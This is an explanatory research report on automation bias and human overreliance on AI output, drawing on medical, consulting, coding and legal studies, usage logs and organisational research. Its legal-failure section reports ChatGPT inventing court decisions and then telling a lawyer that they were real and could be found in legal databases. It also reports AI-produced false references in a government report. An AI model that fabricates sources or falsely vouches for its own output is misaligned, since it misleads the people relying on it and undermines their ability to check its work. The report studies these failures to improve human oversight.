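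Citations strongly influenced the dermatologists. When they thought at least one cited passage supported a wrong answer from CORA, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues consider this a safety risk, because a passage can be about the right disease without proving the answer.

The doctors were not clearly wrong to be persuaded. In cases where only the doctor or CORA was right and the doctor saw support in the citations, CORA was right 121 times out of 144 (84%), so switching to its answer was usually the better choice. When the doctor saw no support, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 such cases, but doctors adopted its answer in only 17 of those 50. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by it may have read the passages more generously.

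### Novices and specialists

The clearest evidence that experience helps, though only partly, comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and co-workers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. All the radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced.

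Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a more reassuring result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs and found that wrong AI predictions did not lower their accuracy. On an easier task, the accuracy of members of the public fell by 21 percentage points when a language model explained a wrong prediction. But the physicians named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen by that much.

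Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that 320 medical students who did the physicians' task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the users who deferred most were those who did worst without AI. Their deference may be reasonable, since people who are usually wrong have the most to gain from mostly accurate advice.

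Other studies found a smaller or different gap between juniors and seniors. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested physicians who used written scan reports to classify deposits in the neck arteries. With a language model's help, junior physicians made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) went from right to wrong, and the senior physicians showed a similar pattern. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

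These results fit together fairly well if expertise protects people by giving them an answer of their own to compare with the machine's. An experienced radiologist can see that a suggestion doesn't match the mammogram. The incorrect readings of neck arteries mostly involved ambiguous reports or borderline categories, where a senior physician had little more basis for judgment than a junior one. With Lyndsay syndrome, nobody had any basis for judgment except the outcomes. On this account, doctors are better protected on cases they could have handled without AI than on those where they most want its help.

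The studies can't establish that expertise itself protects doctors from wrong advice, because none of them randomly assigned expertise. Senior doctors may also resist AI out of habit or pride. In an experiment, that would protect them from wrong advice just as well, but it would also make them reject good advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent as readily as novices, which is another reason for caution, although their finding concerns long periods of monitoring rather than single diagnoses.

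### Written cases instead of patients

Most of these experiments had fewer than 75 participants, who judged cases without seeing the patients. The doctors could not examine anyone, order another test or ask a colleague, and Chanda and colleagues told theirs not to consult anyone. A wrong answer would not harm anyone. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their pathologists may have worked less diligently than usual. The pathologists had no clinical background information and only one view of each sample.

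It is hard to tell whether automation bias is stronger or weaker in clinics than in these experiments. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful and will often get contrary evidence later, such as a failed treatment. But doctors in clinics are tired, interrupted and used to their software. A colleague may not help much, judging by Skitka's paired crews, who made as many errors as people flying alone. Wrong advice was also unusually common in some trials. It affected three of the six cases in Pakistan, while CORA, whose errors were not planted, was wrong about one time in eight.

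### Consultants, programmers and law students

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, is the best-known experiment outside medicine. It gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks closer to their actual work. On product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more work, finished it 25% faster and produced better results than those without it.

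The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading unless they also picked up on details in the notes. About 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. Because the comparison group had no AI, this is good evidence that using GPT-4 led some consultants to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. The introduction didn't protect them, and it may have encouraged them to rely on the model more.

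The task was beyond a model from early 2023, though current models might well solve it. The consultants could not tell from the task itself that it was different from the tasks GPT-4 had helped with.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), by Neil Perry and colleagues, found similar overconfidence among programmers. Forty-seven people, many of them students, completed security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe it was secure.

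In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic legal assignments to complete without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on sources it retrieves. Both tools made the students more productive. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI, but work done with o1-preview contained more. The students' legal training did not keep the additional inventions out of their finished work.

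## Records of real use, surveys and documented failures

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't plant the errors, so they usually don't know which of a chatbot's answers were wrong and can't calculate an overreliance rate. They can still study logs of what people did, survey people about how they work, and trace individual failures back to a skipped check.

### What chat logs record

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at what users wrote straight after an answer in two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. A language model labelled replies "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if they disputed or corrected the answer, and "accepting" if they simply continued the conversation. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 answers that contained something checkable and drew a relevant reply.

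Users may also have checked some of the other 71%. The logs don't record clicks on sources or searches in other windows, so someone who verified an answer elsewhere and then carried on counts as accepting it. On the other hand, someone who asked "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the reassurance comes from the system that gave the answer. The study also leaves out answers to which the user never replied, including the last answer of a conversation, which may well be the one the user acts on. Nobody knows how many of the answers were right, so we can't tell whether 28.7% is far too little scrutiny or more than enough.

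In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. Perhaps this is because faults are easier to notice in a program that doesn't run than in a weak or inaccurate essay.

The assistants' answers appealed to research, reports or experts 31.9% of the time but included a web address only 1.33% of the time. The first figure is probably too high, since a small audit suggested that about a third of the detected phrases were false matches. The second may be too low, because the exported records may have lost some links. Even so, users who wanted to see the evidence generally had to ask for it or find it themselves.

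Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier answers instead of taking the first one and moving on. This is not necessarily careful use, because people can ask for three shorter versions of a letter without checking whether its contents are true.

When Claude produced a finished product, such as a document or a program, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. These two declines fit the idea that polished output makes users less skeptical, but Anthropic also offers more innocent explanations. Facts may matter less in designing an app than in answering a question, and people may test the finished product somewhere else.

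### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf, leave better records than chatbots because the software can log each approval. Before August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users for permission before running many kinds of command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

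The 97% approval rate means little unless we know how many commands deserved approval. If one command in 100 was dangerous, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99%, so these users rejected too many. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex, but it had a commercial reason to think so because it was announcing an automatic check to replace the prompts. The difference in approval rates between commands and plans is better evidence that people review some requests more carefully than others. It doesn't prove carelessness, though, because users can reject a sound plan when they want something else.

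Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in a much larger set of records, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. In Shaw and Nave's terms, this is cognitive offloading if users know what they have delegated and review the results. Delegating how the work is done exposes users to errors that no plan would reveal, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder while carrying out a good plan.

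People also give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that users learn what the agent can do. Those who found it unreliable may also have stopped using it, leaving the more trusting users.

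Programmers often intervene when they use coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent or pushed back in half of their prompts. Only 59% of agent-written code survived into a commit, the version a programmer saves to the project.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others. Yet an automatic scanner found that the resulting commits introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. Users probably push back mostly on faults they can see, like a crash or a missing button, and a security hole may have no visible effect. The projects may also have differed, since people may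 leave everything to an agent when building a quick prototype. These developers were early adopters, so other programmers may push back more or less often.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

At most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is added to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The developers reached the target after ten months.

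| | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, so the change in review was larger than the percentages show. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 were not reviewed by a person, compared with about 99 out of 310 at the end. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more than before but still falling behind.

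A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. If overworked reviewers were letting bad code through, we might expect more reverts, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. This could mean that the review was sound, or that errors were going unnoticed. The revert rate alone can't tell us which, because it depends on more than the quality of the code:

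reverts per change = share of changes with a defect × chance that someone notices × chance that they respond by reverting

Suppose 4% of changes are defective, people notice half of the defects, and they revert half of the ones they notice. The revert rate is then 1%. If less careful review lets the share of defective changes rise to 8%, but people notice only a quarter of the defects and still revert half of those, the revert rate is still 1%.

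Some of the company's other records suggest that review was sound. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to fix a bug in that repository than to add a feature. The automated reviewers may also have caught many errors. The worst defects tend to become apparent when the software runs, whether or not anyone reviewed the code.

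The evidence on the other side is weaker. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time to fix, or new ones the AI had introduced, and the records don't distinguish between them. Revert counts also tend to miss problems that develop slowly, such as code that works today but nobody will be able to maintain in two years.

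The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the company merged many changes so bad that people had to undo them. It provides little evidence about subtler defects, and He and colleagues also conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality. To settle the question, someone would have to closely examine a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed.

This company was unusually keen on AI, but reviewers elsewhere are also short of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For pull requests that did, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024,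 and 46% as many on changes without AI. Since comments on human-written code fell nearly as far, a shortage of time explains most of the decline better than misplaced trust in AI does.

### Colonoscopies after AI

Human review is only useful if people can still spot problems themselves. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors who had got used to such a system searched without it.

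*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that counted only colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

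A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when no mark can appear. This would resemble an omission error that persists after the AI is removed. Budzyń and colleagues cautiously concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies on top of the 648 without AI, so doctors might have missed more because they were tired. The patients may also have changed, and there was no similar group of centres without AI for comparison.

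A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

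| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but this is mostly because those who found more polyps from the start performed a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last period. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, neither group performed detectably better or worse after AI than before it.

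It is still unclear whether using AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps without it. The natural comparison with the Polish doctors is the experienced Norwegian ones, whose odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The plausible range was from 24% lower to 12% higher, without adjusting for changes in their patients. The Polish estimate for adenomas, 31% lower, is outside that range, although the two ranges overlap. But the experienced Norwegians had found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced Norwegians did benefit from AI, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after it was removed, too few to say much about them individually.

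### What people say about their checking

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in which 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some but not all of the time. Another 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. These answers may well be compatible with logs in which users visibly question fewer than a third of answers, because "some of the time" could mean once a month. Chat logs also don't record any of the most common methods people reported, which were looking for more information online, reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said.

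Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information). The main result, as summarised in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), was that workers with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Workers also said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it and from doing tasks to overseeing them. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), workers' confidence in their own abilities was instead associated with continued scrutiny.

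This survey can't show that AI makes people think less, though news reports often cite it as evidence of that. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which require little thought anyway. They may also have become confident because they checked the AI carefully for months and found few mistakes. In either case, confidence and low effort would go together without one causing the other. The workers also rated their own effort, and less effort doesn't necessarily mean worse results, as when an accountant stops adding up columns by hand.

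Self-reports are particularly weak evidence of whether people check, as the simulator pilots' false memories showed. But in the greenhouse gas experiment, researchers counted the errors people missed, and those sceptical of AI missed fewer. This gives the survey some support.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants from a London university to think aloud while using Copilot, which is built into Microsoft's web browser. The participants looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

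Many participants said they would check anything with real consequences, but citations generally reassured them enough that they saw no need to open the links. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, pointed to a citation from a National Health Service trust as a sign of reliability. When the interviewer asked what the website was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, and its name included the word "thyme". The participant still thought the answer was probably correct because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts.

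A questionnaire could not have revealed this, because the same participant might honestly have said that they looked at sources. But the study had only 20 participants, 17 of them women and most of them young, and they had no real decision to make about thyme. It shows how a citation can take the place of a check, but not how common this is among office workers whose email comes with a built-in assistant.

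When participants did want to check Copilot's answers, they usually used a search engine. Those answers had come from a web search, so participants might find the same pages again and mistake them for independent confirmation.

### Invented cases in court filings

In the best-known failure of this kind, ChatGPT gave a lawyer six court decisions, with names, courts and quotations, that did not exist. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, then used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would help.

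Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. The first check failed when LoDuca did not look up the cases, which would have taken a few minutes. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the decisions. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the filing, despite this specific warning from people who had every reason to look carefully.

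In April the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the decisions. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and LoDuca submitted what it generated. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the others were in reputable legal databases. That question would count as checking in the logs that Biswas and Lin studied, but the lawyers needed to look in one of those databases.

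Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, mainly for standing by the cases after others had questioned them. In the earlier terms, their behavior had moved from weak automation bias, where nobody looks at the contrary evidence, to something close to the strong kind. But by then they also had an embarrassing mistake to hide, and Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, so trust in the machine doesn't fully explain what they did after the warning.

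In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in California, a lawyer for the policyholder used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at a second law firm. They worked it into the brief without knowing that AI had helped to write it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

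Michael Wilner, a retired judge who was handling part of the dispute for the court, found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the cases. He couldn't find two of them and asked the lawyers about it. They sent a corrected version that dropped those two but still contained other AI errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 towards the other side's costs. The second firm's lawyers didn't know that their colleague had used AI for the outline, and they could reasonably expect it to rest on real cases.

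Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. It contained just over 500 decisions in early November 2025. Charlotin said that year that new cases had risen from about two a week before the spring to two or three a day. Many involve people without a lawyer, who may have no legal database to check against. Some lawyers have also continued to file such material despite the fines. In 2026, the New Mexico lawyer mentioned at the start of this report was fined the same amount as Mata's lawyers had been three years earlier.

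We can't work out from the count how often lawyers who use AI fail to check it, because nobody records how many filings they prepare with AI. The growth in cases could come from wider use, from more careless use, or from judges and opponents who have learned what to look for. The database also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. It is easy to show that a cited case doesn't exist, but a filing that misstates a real decision may lead only to an ordinary argument between lawyers. Such errors could be more common than invented cases and still rarely appear in the count.

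### False references in a government report

In late 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that it referred to a book that did not exist. The report attributed it to a law professor he knew of, but he had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field.

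Rudge found other false references and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The case, which concerned unlawful welfare debts, was central to the legal background of the review, and the report misspelled the judge's name. Deloitte delivered the report and the department accepted and published it without catching these errors, though either could have exposed the problem by looking up the book or opening the judgment. Rudge, an outside reader, caught it because the book's title seemed odd to someone who knew the field.

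In October 2025 the department published a corrected version with 127 references instead of 141. The new version included a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not publicly say that AI had produced the false references. They look very much like a language model's output, but the evidence of automation bias is weaker here than in *Mata*, where the lawyers testified about what they had asked ChatGPT and what they had believed.

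The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, since much of the review concerned the computer system itself. But if sources could be removed without changing the findings or recommendations, some of them were probably not supporting much. Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. If so, someone would have had to check where each claim came from as well as whether each reference existed.

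## How missing oversight and unclear instructions raise reliance

Deloitte and the Australian employment department each had a chance to look up the invented book, and each could assume the other had done so. How an organisation sets up its work affects how often people rely on AI output without checking it. There may be no reviewer, or the reviewer may lack the time, information or authority to do the job. Staff may get a tool without being told what it is for or what to check. They may also give the model an underspecified prompt, a request that leaves out something the answer depends on, and the model then fills the gap itself.

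| Condition | How a wrong answer gets through | Tested link | Inferred link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | The user expects no questions, skips the check and never hears about the error | People often check more when they must justify their decisions | Office staff check less because nobody reviews them |
| Review in name only | The reviewer approves what they can't judge, and others trust the approval | People use an algorithm more readily if they can override it | Reviewers without authority stop looking for errors |
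| No guidance on use | The user trusts the tool where it is weak, or checks the wrong thing | Training about specific errors prevents some of them | Workplace policies have the same effect |
| Underspecified prompt | The model answers a slightly different question and the user doesn't notice | Models often guess when they should ask | Users accept the wrong guesses |

### Work that nobody reviews

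When someone sends out a chatbot's draft without a review, every error they miss reaches the reader. The lack of review may also make them miss more errors, because they answer to nobody and nobody tells them which drafts were wrong. In Jones's experiment, students learned from an adviser's bad record only when someone revealed the correct answers. A reviewer could supply that information in an office, but the students got feedback immediately, so ordinary reviews may teach staff less.

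Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Among employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of it. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. People rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the first two figures may be too low. But the survey doesn't show that a lack of guidance caused the mistakes.

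### Which kinds of accountability help

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability, using the same kind of simulated flight task as in their earlier work. Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who measures only how quickly staff finish does not hold them accountable in either way and may encourage them to skip checks.

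The results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance in the simulator, but this made no significant difference. However, the pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable had checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also looked at whether people felt accountable, in two groups of participants.

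The link between pilots' feeling accountable and checking their instruments is weak evidence of cause, because conscientious pilots may do both. The students' result is stronger evidence because the experimenters decided who was accountable. The two results may differ because airline pilots already answer for their mistakes every working day, so a few sentences from an experimenter add little. If so, new accountability should help most where people have had little of it. That would include many office uses of chatbots, though nobody in these experiments was using one.

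In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in general. They concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain how they decided to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People who know what the boss wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did, as Mata's lawyers did when the judge asked for copies of the cases.

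By this standard, telling staff that they are "responsible for all AI-assisted work" is a weak form of accountability, because it assigns blame after an error comes to light but doesn't require anyone to explain how they checked. A manager could instead pick two AI-assisted documents each week and ask each author to show where the main figures came from. This would be closer to what Lerner and Tetlock describe and would take less time than reviewing everything.

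Accountability could also make people rely on AI too little. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla expect people under greater accountability to think more critically about advice and so notice that even an adviser with a good record is imperfect. Previous research suggests that people punish algorithms more than humans for such imperfections. An employee who expects to explain every mistake may reject an accurate tool because a mistake made by following software is harder to defend than one made using their own judgment.

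Wilkins points out in an Arizona State University thesis that most accountability research concerns people working with other people, with surprisingly little on people working with automation. Applying the findings to chatbots therefore involves some guesswork.

### How a second person can weaken the first one's care

Adding another person, the obvious way to provide oversight, may not reduce errors. In Skitka's crew experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. One student in each pair flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

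Across the whole experiment, the average was 1.85 missed events out of the six that the aid did not flag, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same one only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or roughly 0.6 events out of six. The experiment would easily have detected a difference that large. So the second student added much less than a second independent observer should.

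The multiplication problems may be part of the reason. The other likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Skitka's data from the earlier solo experiment also fit this explanation, if the aid counts as a partner. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more of the events it didn't flag (0.44). But they answered that question after the flights, and may have been explaining their errors to themselves.

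How much each person can relax before the second one becomes useless is easy to work out. If each catches a share *q* of the errors independently:

share caught by at least one person = 1 − (1 − q)²

Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. Two reviewers who stay equally careful will together catch 84%, assuming they miss errors independently. If each relaxes and catches only 50%, the pair still catches 75%. If each catches only 37%, the pair catches about 60%, the same as one careful reviewer but with twice the work. Pairs who find the same errors difficult will catch fewer than these figures predict.

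In a parallel study of professional pilots flying in crews, NASA researchers found that automation bias persisted. The study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

In a more recent experiment, the partner was a robot. Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half saw which defects a robot had already marked. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the images and searched about as much of each one. Towards the end, though, those working after the robot found on average 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of them.

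The sample was small, but the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention and casts doubt on measuring oversight by logging how long reviewers spend on a document. The experiment also resembles the usual arrangement for generative AI, in which a person reviews the system's output.

When two people review a document in turn, each has an excuse to check it less carefully. The first expects the second to catch any serious errors, and the second sees that the first has approved it.

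Social loafing shrinks when others can see what each person contributed. In a 1981 study by Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané, people asked to shout as loudly as they could made less noise in groups, but not if they believed the experimenters could measure each voice separately. The equivalent for AI-assisted documents would be to have one reviewer check the figures and the other the quotations, and to record who checked what. This extrapolates from shouting to proofreading, but it would be easy to try.

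### Reviewers in name only

A reviewer can lack the time to check every draft. Suppose a team produces 200 AI drafts a day and checking one properly takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 20 hours, but the only reviewer has eight. If the reviewer checks 80 drafts properly and approves the other 120 unread, and a proper check catches 60% of errors, the review catches 24% of errors overall. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, the reviewer approves an average of 7.6 wrong drafts each day. Someone who assumes all 200 were properly checked would expect an average of four wrong drafts to get through.

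ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off on denials of more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first flagged the claims as mismatches between a test or treatment and the patient's diagnosis. Cigna replied that the process applied to routine, low-cost procedures and sped up payment to doctors. The software was not generative AI, and the review time doesn't show how many denials were wrong. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors applied no medical judgment to most of these decisions.

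Laboratory evidence that time pressure raises reliance is weaker than such cases suggest. The countdown in the pathology experiment raised reliance slightly, and Shaw and Nave's time limit did not raise it at all. Those participants still had 10 or 30 seconds for a single small judgment, so we can infer little from the experiments about a reviewer who has 20 hours of work to do in eight.

Reviewers may also lack information. Bertolucci warns that reliance on AI systems can make the criteria behind decisions opaque and leave managers with less discretion. A manager who sees a recommendation to reject a supplier, but not the delivery records behind it, can only judge whether it sounds reasonable. If the manager can't access the contrary evidence, approving a wrong recommendation isn't automation bias by Mosier and Skitka's definition.

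In March 2003, a US Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border after the system classified the returning aircraft as an enemy missile. The crew could have held fire, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, lacked their full communications equipment, and had received training that did not focus on identifying false alarms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of AEGIS, another air-defence system, to argue that an organisation's training and procedures affect how well its operators control automation. The two systems were used in different circumstances, so the comparison illustrates this argument more than it proves it.

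Authority is the least tested part of oversight. A junior employee who can comment on an AI-written report but not delay it will probably stop commenting eventually. The evidence for this comes mostly from experience of how organisations work, and the experiments described so far let every participant make the final decision.

Review in name only can also be worse than no review, because it reassures people. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) let 292 people choose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to monitor and adjust its predictions raised that share by 7 percentage points. They were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's predictions were least accurate, and their adjustments made the decisions less accurate.

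Mary Cummings, an engineering researcher and former US Navy pilot, describes another route to reliance in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. An interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the consequences of their actions, particularly if they see the computer as a legitimate authority. When a person only approves what a system recommends, each step can seem like someone else's decision. Cummings argues this mainly from military examples and psychological theory, and Skitka's correlation between errors and off-loaded responsibility modestly supports it.

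### Telling people what to check

Language models have uneven, or "jagged", abilities (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so users can't judge what to check by how difficult a task seems. Someone who knows the tool's record has to tell them.

Telling people to be careful does little to reduce their reliance on automated aids. In the crew experiment, which Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, an order to verify every message made no detectable difference. Training helped when it also warned students that people tend to over-rely on such aids and explained how to avoid the errors. It cut commission errors by about a third, but these students still followed 43% of the wrong messages.

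None of the training reduced omission errors. A wrong message at least gives people a reason to check, but when the aid gives no alert, they would have to scan the gauges constantly to notice that something is wrong. The same difficulty is likely to arise when a chatbot summarises a contract and leaves out the penalty clause. A rule to verify everything in the summary won't reveal the clause, so someone has to search the contract for what the summary left out.

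Letting people experience failures may work better than describing them. For *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail sometimes during training later checked more of the relevant information before following its advice, though still not all of it. An employer could similarly collect real errors that a chatbot has made in the firm's work and ask new staff to find them. General courses on AI seem to offer less protection. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training and still did much worse when GPT-4o's advice contained errors.

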